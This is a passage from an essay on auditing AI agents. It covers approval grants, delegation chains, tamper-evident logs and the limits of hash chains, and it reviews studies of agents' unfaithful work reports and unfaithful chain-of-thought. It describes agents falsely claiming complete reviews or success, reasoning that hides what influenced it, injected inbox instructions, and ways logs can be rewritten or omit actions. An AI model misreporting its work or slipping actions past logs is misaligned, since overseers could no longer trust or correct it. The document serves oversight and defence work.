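In state B, the auditor examines an email labelled tx-19. The server's log shows that a user called Alvarez approved a grant for a particular recipient and file at 10:02:11 on 4 March. The agent's log shows that it sent the email under that grant at 10:02:14, and the gateway delivered it a second later to the same recipient with a matching hash. The email complied with P-7. This settles the matter for one email, but the firm still has to check all the others from March. It would also be very hard for Alvarez to maintain "I never approved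 that" unless somebody else had used the account.

State C concerns tx-23, an email sent to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a click on "confirm" in its chat window, under Alvarez's account, but no grant. The gateway confirms the delivery. The server's log contains no grant covering the email, and if that log is complete, none ever existed. This one email contradicts the firm's claim about the whole month. It shows that the permission the firm required was missing, but Alvarez may still have meant to send the document.

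The firm could object that a person did approve tx-23, since Alvarez apparently clicked, and in the ordinary sense of "approve" it might be right. The objection fails only because P-7 defines approval as a grant. Without that policy, the auditor would have had nothing to test. Zhao points out that a claim like "our agent is safe" fails before anyone opens a log. So euphemistic orders may be less useful than they were, but a vague policy can still protect a firm.

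State D concerns tx-31. The agent's log lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link the email to other records, and a storage migration has destroyed the server's log for that hour. Zhao's general argument explains why the auditor cannot give a verdict. Alvarez may have approved a grant whose entry the migration destroyed, or nobody may have approved anything. Both histories leave the same surviving records, so any rule that returned "complied" or "violated" would be wrong in one of them. The auditor is again in the same position as the Church Committee. Zhao would report the lost log as a failure of the firm's record-keeping, but not as a violation of P-7, and neither finding counts against Alvarez.

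The case also shows that it is much easier to prove a violation than to prove compliance, which helps investigators but makes it hard for honest firms to clear themselves. One authenticated email and a complete list of grants can disprove the claim, but even a hundred emails like tx-19 cannot establish it if one other delivery remains unexplained. The agent's own log can't supply the missing proof, because it may omit emails.

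### What a click proves

tx-19 and tx-23 differ in where the evidence of approval comes from. In tx-23, it comes from the software under investigation, because the agent's own interface displayed the prompt and recorded the click. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) says that such clicks "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and calls for each one to be tied to a grant. The server might send a notification to an app on the user's phone, wait for an answer, and then issue a permission that other systems can verify. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force has adopted the draft, which acknowledges that approvals mid-task may need more design work.

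Grants are one way to provide authenticated delegation, a term used in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues. It should let outsiders verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the specific action. People already do something similar when they let a calendar app read their appointments. Nian and colleagues note that this covers only the moment of authorisation, not the rest of the run.

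A click or a grant doesn't show what the approver understood. The grant for tx-19 refers to the file by its hash, a string of letters and digits that a human reader can't interpret. Alvarez may have read every page of the document or approved it without reading any. A server could also log when it displayed the request, and an approval half a second later would suggest that nobody had read it. But during a ten-minute delay, Alvarez could just as easily have been doing something else.

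People who see many of these prompts tend to stop reading them. Anthropic and the search company Perplexity have warned the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about this approval fatigue. Zhao recommends asking a person to approve a defined batch through the server instead of confirming each action in the chat window. P-7 allows this, since one grant may list several documents for the same recipient. Considering twelve documents carefully as a batch is probably better than approving each one by reflex, but Zhao has not tested the method, and people can approve a batch carelessly too.

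Blame requires relevant knowledge as well as a part in the harm, and even a perfect approval record doesn't prove that Alvarez had that knowledge. A grant also strengthens the evidence mainly against the person who approved it. It doesn't name the manager who gave Alvarez two hundred documents to get through before Friday. Better approval records could therefore make it easier to blame the wrong person, if investigators assume that whoever is named in the approval field is responsible.

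### Who started the task?

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents. Nian and colleagues describe an agent A that hands a task to an agent B. B uses a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service and gets sensitive data back. If the log records only B's call, an auditor can tell which agent acted, but not that A had asked it to or which person had asked A. The checking program that Nian and colleagues tested also reliably captures the agent making the call but not the full chain behind it.

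In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources. They describe a chain of authority that runs from a human user through the deployer, a main agent and its sub-agents to the tools. Ideally, anyone should be able to trace an action to a person, check that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They conclude that few documented deployments reliably allow all three across the whole chain.

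A log can also identify the right user and still mislead an investigator about where an instruction came from. An agent that reads an inbox may find instructions in a stranger's message and follow them, sending an email under Alvarez's authority that Alvarez never asked for. Surapani and colleagues therefore track the source of the content separately from the source of the authority. Investigators need both records because, with only the user's name, they would identify the victim of the trick.

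Permissions can drift from what was intended as work is handed over. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that each handover needs a permission that others can verify and rules that keep that permission within bounds as the task changes. Cryptography can stop a sub-agent from expanding the permission it received. But if a model chose that permission, the record of the handover does not show that any person thought it appropriate.

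Nian and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a chain after the logs were gone. Their method hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, so an auditor with the key can tell which agent wrote which part of a text. It attributed 82 to 87 percent of the word fragments correctly when four to six agents worked together. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, its score for identifying agents was only 21 to 24 percent, though rival methods scored at most about 4 percent. The technique might help to find the agent that added a confidential price to an email, but even a perfect result would not identify the person who set that agent to work.

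### What the guidance asks agents to record

The international guidance agreed in Singapore in 2026 has the longest list of what developers should log: the agent's inputs, its tool calls with their parameters, the outputs and outcomes, its reasoning, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. It also recommends that users be able to inspect what an agent did for them. Where several agents work together, it makes whoever runs the coordinating system responsible for keeping the trail coherent. That gives investigators an organisation to question if the trail is broken, although the guidance has no legal force.

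Kasselman and colleagues ask for less detail but state it more exactly. Their draft requires every audit event to include at least:

- the verified identity of the agent
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the decision to allow or refuse it
- the time and an identifier that links related events
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
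- any later withdrawal of permission, and its cause

Zhao points out that this list leaves out the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. An entry for tx-23 could contain all seven items and still not show where the document went. By Nian and colleagues' reasoning, P-7 would then be undecidable for every email in the log. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, asks for these details. Adding them would be a modest change to the draft, and probably the most important one for the email case.

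Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose four kinds of record, covering conversations with users, actions, handovers of authority, and changes in permission. The user's software, the agent and the outside service would each keep records, linked by shared identifiers. The service would record the request it received, not the agent's version of it. An auditor could then trace a calendar booking back to the prompt that led to it and work out which permissions were in force at the time.

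The sample entries show what this might uncover. All carry the same identifier, as if they came from a single run. An agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, and at 10:02 a user approves a change that adds permission to write to the calendar. These are only placeholders, and the sequence is probably unintentional, but in a real investigation someone would have to explain why the agent acted two minutes before the approval. An oral briefing rarely leaves evidence that precise.

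Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the proposal cannot deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among all the operators. It is also an early individual draft, and the May 2026 version was due to expire in November. A more formal international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by October 2026, and the EU's AI Act will require some high-risk systems to keep automatic logs.

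### What no log contains

In the leaked-document example, the sales executive told her team to clear the backlog, and someone on the team then had to pass the task to the agent. If an employee typed it in, the log begins with that employee's user account, because it records whoever was signed in. An executive who never uses the agent may therefore be as absent from its records as Medina's words were from the army's files. Investigators can ask the employee what the executive said, but then they are back to comparing memories. They do at least have the employee's typed instruction and can ask why the employee worded it that way.

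The log also does not show why the executive chose the goal. "Answer every enquiry by Friday" is a clear instruction, and an agent could carry it out without breaking any written rule. The deadline might still have been reckless, because nobody could check that many attachments in the time. Someone may have warned the executive about this in a meeting. An auditor who tests each email against P-7 would not find this out, because the policy covers grants, not whether the task was sensible.

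There is a similar gap between an agent's goal and its permissions. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its "mission" and expect a person or software to translate it into a list of permissions before the work starts. Their draft does not cover how to do this. A great deal of responsibility may lie in this translation, because it might turn "answer the enquiries" into "open the pricing folder and write to anyone".

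The decision to deploy the agent was made even earlier. A configuration file can show that the agent was free to email any address, and a change history may include the user account of the administrator who set it up. Neither shows who wanted the agent to have that freedom or which risks they had considered. Zhao notes that NIST's current draft templates for AI documentation cover only models and data sets and leave whole systems to future work, so the templates have no defined place for approval steps or limits on an agent's actions.

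Logging the agent in more detail wouldn't fill these gaps, because the agent isn't present when people make the decisions. Dennis Thompson's advice to name overseers in advance would help more. If the firm had to record which manager approved the agent's access to the pricing folder, and get that manager's signature, investigators would know whom to question even if they never learned what the executive said to her team.

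## Can a log be trusted when the party it may incriminate keeps it?

The firm in the leaked-document example keeps the agent's log on its own servers. If the log shows that the firm broke its own policy, the firm's administrators have the access and a motive to change the log. Engineers have had good tools for detecting such changes since the 1990s, but these tools work much less well against someone who controls what goes into the log.

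### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

A hash function produces short fingerprints like the ones that policy P-7 requires for attachments. Changing one comma in a file changes its fingerprint completely, and there is no known practical way to make two different files with the same one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each log entry also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a server that authorises agents' tool calls and computes the fingerprint of entry *i* in its log as

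*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁*, *i*, content of entry *i*)

where H is a standard hash function called SHA-256. Here is a log of three entries, with made-up fingerprints of four characters instead of the real sixty-four:

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:40, agent opens the pricing folder | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | 10:42, agent emails prices.pdf to the buyer | a41f | 7c02 |
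| 3 | 10:45, agent marks the enquiry as answered | 7c02 | e95b |

Suppose an administrator changes "prices.pdf" to "brochure.pdf" in entry 2, which changes the entry's fingerprint from 7c02 to 3d88. Even if the administrator overwrites the old fingerprint in entry 2, entry 3 still contains 7c02, and anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

The last entry in a hash chain is easier to change than earlier ones, because no later entry contains its fingerprint. Right after an incident, the last entry may well be the embarrassing one. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. A plain hash chain exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry. In a test in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), deleting entries from the end also went unnoticed, because nothing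 recorded how long the chain should be.

With a little more time, the administrator can rewrite everything. After changing entry 2 to "brochure.pdf", they recompute its fingerprint as 3d88, put that into entry 3, and recompute entry 3's fingerprint as b610. The new chain is consistent. A computer can do this for thousands of entries in seconds.

Digital signatures protect a log from the firm that keeps it only if someone else holds the secret key. A signer uses that key to mark a text, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. This stops a hacker or an ordinary employee from forging entries, but a firm that holds its own key can sign a rewritten log as easily as it signed the original. Nian and colleagues rank signatures as the strongest of four levels of protection, above hash chains, append-only storage and no protection,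 reasoning that outsiders can verify a signed record without relying on the system that produced it. That ranking makes sense for outside threats, but much less sense when the signer is the suspect.

The log needs a checkpoint, a copy of the latest fingerprint that another party holds. If the firm had sent e95b to its auditor at 10:46, the rewritten chain ending in b610 would not match it. The auditor would need only the fingerprint, and nobody can recover the emails from that. Checkpoints also expose a firm that keeps two chains, one for its regulator and one for its client. Each chain is valid when checked alone, and in tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues only a checkpoint revealed the second one. But a checkpoint protects only the entries written before it, so anyone who takes control of the log can still change entries made since the last checkpoint.

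Someone outside the firm has to hold the checkpoint. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log run by the operator still requires auditors to trust the operator. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a logging system for agents on personal computers and concedes that it has the same weakness, because a person with full administrator rights could stop the software, edit the stored data and rebuild the log. The firm could lodge its checkpoints with a commercial timestamping service, a shared public log like those that record websites' security certificates, or a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain when the two sides in a dispute never agreed on a neutral party. They estimate its cost at $2.30 per 100,000 entries, with a checkpoint after every hundred entries. They accept that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler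 when the firm and the auditor already know each other, as is probably true in the case of the leaked document.

### An email that nobody entered

Suppose the harness sent the email but never recorded it as entry 2. The chain then goes directly from the entry for the pricing folder to the entry for the answered enquiry. Every fingerprint matches, the signature is genuine, and the log matches the auditor's checkpoint, because the firm computed that checkpoint from a log that already lacked the email.

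Zhao proves that no amount of protection for the log can solve this problem. The proof assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may omit actions but never invents them. It also assumes that independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including all the records it leaves. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the firm's claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

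By the lemma, if two worlds leave the same records but the claim is true in only one of them, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. The proof generalises the reasoning about email tx-31. A rule that reads the same records returns the same verdict, so either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of the worlds.

The firm claims that a person approved every outside email through a grant. The agent may have sent only emails *a* and *b*, both with grants, or it may also have sent *c* without a grant and omitted it from the log. The auditor receives the same signed log of *a* and *b* in either case, so the log alone can never support the claim.

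Auditors distinguish a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed its entries, from its completeness, meaning that no entry is missing. Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints protect integrity but don't ensure completeness, so a vendor who offers "tamper-proof logs" as proof that an agent behaved well is promising too much. The problem may be worse in practice than in Zhao's model, which assumes that the audited party never invents entries. A dishonest firm could also add a false record of a click on "confirm" from an employee's account.

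Zhao's email case includes an example of this, state E. The firm hands over a hash-chained, signed log, and it passes every check. It lists three outside emails with attachments, but the mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The authorisation server has no grant for the fourth. This looks like a violation, but policy P-7 covers only emails that the agent sent, and there are three explanations for the extra one:

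- The agent sent it by a route that the harness did not log.
- The log once contained the entry and someone removed it, then rebuilt the chain.
- A person used the same account.

The auditor therefore can't reach a verdict on this email. A checkpoint held outside the firm could have ruled out the second explanation, but there wasn't one. The gateway's records could also have settled the matter if they had shown which program submitted each message. Still, the auditor learned about the email only because there were records besides those kept by the firm's agent.

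### Why one exception is enough

Email tx-23 alone contradicted the firm's claim about March, and under Zhao's model, gaps elsewhere in the evidence could not change that. If reliable records show that the agent sent an outside email, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it, then every possible course of events consistent with those records includes the violation.

Supporting the claim is much harder. If the agent had sent one unapproved email and left it out of its log, the claim would be false but the log would look the same. If the independent records would also be the same, the lemma applies and the verdict is undecidable. An honest firm can therefore support the claim only with evidence that such an email would have changed, such as the log of a gateway that every outside email must pass through.

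The firm's complete grant log exposed the violation in tx-23, but the firm avoided a verdict on tx-31 because an hour of records was lost. A firm that expects its records to reveal violations is therefore better off keeping poor ones, unless somebody penalises it for the gaps.

### What real harnesses keep

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how far these problems affect software that people use. The title refers to the courtroom rule about second-hand evidence, which they apply to any record backed only by its writer's word. They first examined the source code of sixteen open-source agent frameworks, mostly for writing software, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Thirteen kept no lasting audit log, because they saved sessions only so that users could resume them or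 rewrote their own history in normal use. The other three kept their own append-only logs, one with a checksum.

A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A second model from another company agreed with fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that passed. Human annotators checked other parts of the audit but not this one. The study didn't cover closed products such as Claude Code, so it doesn't show whether commercial vendors do better.

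Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to aider, a coding assistant, and made aider falsify its records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a statement, which the model never made, that all the tests had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because a valid hash can be computed for a false entry as well as a true one.

Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several together, the harness rejects them, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the model's reply nor the rejection. In 28 ordinary runs, the model made 412 tool calls, of which 37, spread across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. The harness had rejected 21 of the missing calls because they came in a batch and 14 because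 they contained an argument it did not accept, while the other two remain unexplained.

The harness refused nearly all of these calls, so the records mostly left out attempts rather than completed actions. Attempts can matter too, as when an agent rewords an email that a policy check has blocked. Dai and colleagues checked 365 unaltered records and found that 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from one program, SWE-agent. That rate is fairly low, but a reader can't tell from a record itself whether it is one of the 33.

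### Can a careful reader tell?

The benchmark in *Hearsay* measures how well people and models can judge a record that someone else gives them. Five harnesses each ran fourteen small programming tasks twice, for a total of 140 runs. Eight tasks recreated failures from real incidents, and six came from a standard set of software bugs. Three language models then read the records and explained what had gone wrong.

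With the log, the three models identified the fault in 91, 74 and 81 percent of runs, compared with 17 percent or less when they had only the final code. An honest log is therefore very useful for finding out why an agent failed. But the models overestimated the strength of their evidence. They said that 87 to 96 percent of the passages they cited rested on more than the agent's own words, when only 41 to 69 percent did.

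To test whether readers would notice tampering, Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and changed one thing in each copy. They removed an item, rewrote one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one), or added something that never happened. Each reader saw one version at a time and decided whether someone had altered it.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records wrongly flagged |
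|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Humans, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85 percent detection rate is less impressive because an auditor who relied on Gemini would also suspect about two honest records in five. Claude noticed large changes about as often as small ones.

The researchers deliberately made the test hard, refining their alterations over five rounds until a strong model could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when given both versions side by side. The twenty human readers were volunteers who knew the researchers, so professional investigators might do better. Newer models might also do better, but neither investigators nor models can find an omission that leaves no trace in the record.

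Of the 28 falsified aider records, 14 were missing a reply and 14 contained an invented statement about the tests. When the researchers asked directly whether each record was faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek did worse, doubting 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. Both caught the invented statement more often, Claude in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11, because the statement mentioned a test run for which the record contained no output. But when the researchers asked Claude only what had happened, which is the question investigators usually ask first, it quoted the invented statement as the agent's own report every time.

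### Adding a second writer

A harness has to contact the model and act on files and programs. Dai and colleagues placed a separate logging system at both points. One part copied every request to the model and every reply, and the other recorded which processes ran and which files changed. A short program then compared this separate log with the harness's own record. It counted events missing from the harness's record as omissions, and entries that appeared only there as inventions or rewrites.

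The comparison found all 28 falsehoods that aider's own hash chain had missed. The researchers then tested the method on single records without the originals, as an auditor would have to.

| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 84 new runs with GPT-5.5, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Held-out records from five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |

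The first row is the better evidence because the researchers published the rules and exceptions for that test in their code repository before the runs began. The comparison found missing items in 15 of the 84 clean records, but these were tool calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped. In the second test, the researchers added some exceptions after reading the records. With only the exceptions they had named in advance, they would have flagged 37 clean records instead of one.

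They also checked whether the program had flagged no clean records only because its rules were too weak to flag anything. When they compared clean records with a different task's ledger, the program flagged all 199. They later extended the fixed rules to two more harnesses and caught 52 of 56 alterations, again without flagging a clean record. They reached that figure only after correcting how their script read one harness's database.

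A determined forger can still find gaps in the check. The researchers gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to get one fabrication past the check in each of 100 attempts. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 copied a genuine sentence to a place where it did not belong, and all of them succeeded because the check tested only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. The researchers fixed this with one line of code after the first 50 attempts, and the repaired version caught all of the second 50.

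A harness can also give the model false information. In one experiment, the harness changed the output of a failed test to a pass before the model or the record received it, so the ledger of model traffic contained the false result. The other half of the ledger exposed the change, because the computer reports whether a test program succeeded regardless of what the harness sends the model. Comparing the two halves detected the change in all 11 runs where the harness had a failure to hide, and raised no alarm in 14 runs without tampering. An investigator therefore needs records of both what the software did and what it sent the model. Comparing them would not catch a false statement made by the model itself, since both records would contain it.

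The benefit came from comparing the two records mechanically, so just giving auditors the second record would not be enough. When Dai and colleagues gave model readers the ledger along with the original record, the readers identified faults no more often than without it. These results are limited to programming tasks of at most seven minutes, but the method resembles how accountants compare a company's books with its bank statements, and there is no obvious reason it should fail for email.

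### Who controls the second writer?

In these experiments, the operator could control the ledger but the harness could not. Dai and colleagues assume that the operator, which runs the whole system, is honest. A dishonest operator could falsify both the record and the ledger so that they match, and an auditor comparing them would find no discrepancy.

Zhao's case has a milder version of this problem. The mail gateway and the authorisation server are run by different teams from the agent's, but within the same firm. This separation offers good protection if the suspect is the sales executive, who presumably can't order the IT department to delete delivery records, but poor protection if it is the chief executive, who can. Tampering would at least require more people to collude, and any of them might talk, as John Dean did about Watergate.

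Records held outside the firm are easier to trust than its own log. The buyer's mail server received the confidential price document, and the buyer has no reason to hide this to protect the firm. The company that supplies the model may also keep copies of the calls made to it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in their GPT-5.5 runs, and all matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

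The model's vendor may have its own reasons to mislead an investigator, since the firm's lawyers are trying to blame it. This conflict can help the investigator, because the firm and the vendor would each gain by exposing a false record that the other kept. That benefit disappears when one company supplies both the model and the harness, as OpenAI does with Codex, because the two records then come from the same source. Cryptography can make it harder for one record holder to change its story later, but it can't prevent all of them from colluding.

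### Cost, privacy and other exits

Protected logging adds very little delay. Nian and colleagues measured 8.3 milliseconds per tool call for their whole checking program, including the network trip and the policy check, and 95 percent of calls took less than 14.7 milliseconds. Systems that do less work are faster. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports about 2.7 milliseconds for approving an action and sealing its record. Copying the model traffic in *Hearsay* took a median of 1.2 milliseconds, and Bindschaedler and colleagues took about 0.05 milliseconds to add an entry to their chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports about 0.17 milliseconds for all its checks on a request. These are developers' measurements of their own prototypes, mostly without heavy traffic, but a model call takes seconds, so the added delay would be small even if it were ten times longer.

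Storage is a slightly better objection. Bindschaedler and colleagues used 512 bytes per entry, compared with 272 for an ordinary log. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the second writer's ledger needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the harness's records, but the version the researchers stored was 2.78 times as large because two harnesses rewrote their entire file at every step and the ledger kept each version. Better compression would reduce the extra storage, and most firms could afford it anyway.

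Privacy is a harder problem, because a second writer that copies all model traffic also copies every confidential document the agent reads, leaving the firm with two stores to protect. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to check the auditor's rule, such as an email's recipient and the fingerprint of its attachment. Those fields would be enough to test P-7, but not to catch a harness that had invented a sentence. Dai and colleagues compared the full text to catch that.

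Encryption eases the conflict somewhat. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can read only those three. This depends on the firm's cooperation, though. If the firm loses the encrypted content, the checkpoint proves only that a log existed. The server in *aiAuthZ* makes content unreadable after a set period to comply with requests for deletion. It records each deletion, and the chain still verifies because the fingerprints remain. An investigator could then prove that the agent sent something at 10:42 but could not read what it sent. If the buyer still had the price document, the investigator could compare its fingerprint with the one in the log to see whether it was the same file.

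Neither encryption nor storage helps with actions that never pass through the second writer. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their recorder does not guarantee a complete log, because an action that bypasses the gateway leaves no entry. They suggest running the gateway on special hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running, but they have not built this. Dai and colleagues did block all network access from their harnesses except through the logging system during the GPT-5.5 runs, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

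Most offices would find that difficult. A mail gateway can hold a complete record of email, but an agent with a web browser could upload the price document to the buyer's website instead. The firm would have to route every connection the agent could use, including web traffic and file sharing, through systems that keep their own records. Even then, an employee could photograph the document and send it from a private phone.

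## Can the agent's own account of its work and reasons be believed?

On Friday evening the sales executive will probably read the agent's work report rather than its log. The report might end with "All enquiries answered with the standard brochure." If the agent actually sent a buyer the confidential price document, she can excuse herself by saying she was told the work was done.

People have good reasons to read an agent's report before its log. The report takes a minute to read, while the log of a long task may contain hundreds of tool calls. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often hand over a task and come back to a report, and that agents resuming the work later also rely on such records. Investigators may start with the report too, because it helps them decide what to look for in the log. If several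 agents share a job, the main agent may base its report on its sub-agents' reports, so the executive reads a summary of summaries.

Poindexter protected Reagan by deliberately keeping him uninformed, and he could change his story when prosecutors charged him. An agent's false report can also protect a leader without anyone planning it, and the leader may be sincere in claiming not to have known. The strength of that excuse depends partly on how often agents' reports are false.

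### How often work reports are wrong

Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 real conversations between software developers and coding agents. They took one of the agent's reports from each where they could, and kept the 435 that described work. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another checked the result. They called a claim unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or it went beyond what the records established. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

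The evidence on what kinds of mistakes agents make comes from a different sample, made up of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent wrote "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | It reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
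| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | It named a cause that its tests had not isolated |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It called a new version "deployed and healthy" because of a check on the old one |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because some claims fit two categories. They cover only errors that users noticed, so the mix among unnoticed errors could differ.

A false report can describe a lot of real work. In the "Done" example, the agent had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but the changes had gone to another copy of the project, so the developer's request remained unresolved. A manager who glanced at the test results would have been reassured.

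All these data come from coding sessions in public projects whose developers agreed to share their logs. Agents may misreport office work more often than coding work, or less often. But a programmer usually finds out fairly soon that a program doesn't work, while the executive may not learn what the buyer received until somebody complains. So false reports could go unnoticed for longer in an office, even if they are no more common there.

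Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents built on twelve models five file-review tasks closer to office work, such as turning a team's backlog into a planning brief or checking a billing service for security problems. The files were short enough for every model to read in full, and the instructions asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review. The researchers used the record of tool calls to work out which files each agent had read, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

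Even so, the agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs. The agent admitted the gap in its report in only about a fifth of these incomplete runs. It claimed a complete review in 53 percent of them and didn't mention the gap in another 27 percent. The share of incomplete runs with either kind of misleading report ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

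The executive's excuse is stronger when the agent falsely reports "I reviewed every file" than when its report doesn't mention coverage, because a manager can notice the omission and ask. Claude Opus 5 always said something about coverage, but it falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 made that false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but said nothing about coverage in 54.

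The misleading reports also hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32 percent. Requiring agents to use sub-agents led them to open every file more often, but when they left a review incomplete, 83 to 100 percent of their reports were still misleading, depending on the model.

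These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers designed large, scattered collections of files when simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. The rates also come from only five tasks. The 37 percent from real sessions is a better guide to ordinary work, at least in programming.

### How good is the excuse?

Dennis Thompson argues that any competent official should expect certain common faults, and false work reports now seem to be one of them. In one large sample, more than a third of reports contained an unfaithful claim. A manager who knows this and still accepts reports unchecked is knowingly taking a risk. The risk is most serious when an agent claims that an irreversible action is safe. Minor claims, such as a count of pending tasks, don't need to be checked.

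There is little point in delegating work if managers have to go through it all again, but software can do much of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra and their list of typical errors to compare each claim in a report with the log. In a test on 2,356 claims, it caught 87 percent of the unfaithful ones, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. When the researchers just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60 percent, and 79 percent of its alarms were correct. They warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, so it may be less accurate than these figures suggest. Still, a firm could run a check like this before a report reaches the executive, and a firm that chose not to would have a weaker excuse for missing unfaithful claims.

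The vendor may also be partly to blame. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards agents for reports that look successful, because the software or people grading them can't always tell whether the work was done. They didn't test this, but they note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3. If they are right, the firm's lawyers can argue that the vendor trained the agent to mislead users. The vendor's lawyers will presumably reply that its documentation warned customers to check.

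### Does written reasoning show why an agent acted?

Many models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The guidance agreed in Singapore recommends logging this reasoning. Tool calls show that the agent attached the price document, and the reasoning might show why it chose that file, but only if the text mentions what actually influenced the model.

An agent's account of its reasoning may not match what it did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Researchers examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined something like a memorised table of approximate sums with other calculations. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. That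 method is correct, but the explanation left out the approximate sums the model had used.

Researchers have tested this on a larger scale by asking a model the same question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, presumably because of the hint, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned such hints 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time.

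Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on twelve models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7 percent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 percent for the worst model to 89.9 percent for the best. These rates are higher than in the earlier test partly because this test was easier. DeepSeek-R1's score rose to 75 percent, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A second way of scoring the same answers gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent, so the exact numbers don't mean very much. It is safer to conclude that models often mention what changed their answer but also often leave it out.

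Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They mentioned 79 percent of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 54 percent of those that cited a professor and 36 percent of those that cited the model's own supposed earlier answer. Young also used a cruder method, counting keywords, and found signs of the hint in about 88 percent of reasoning texts but only 29 percent of final answers. Someone who reads only the final answer will therefore miss much of what the reasoning contains, which is a good argument for keeping the reasoning in the log.

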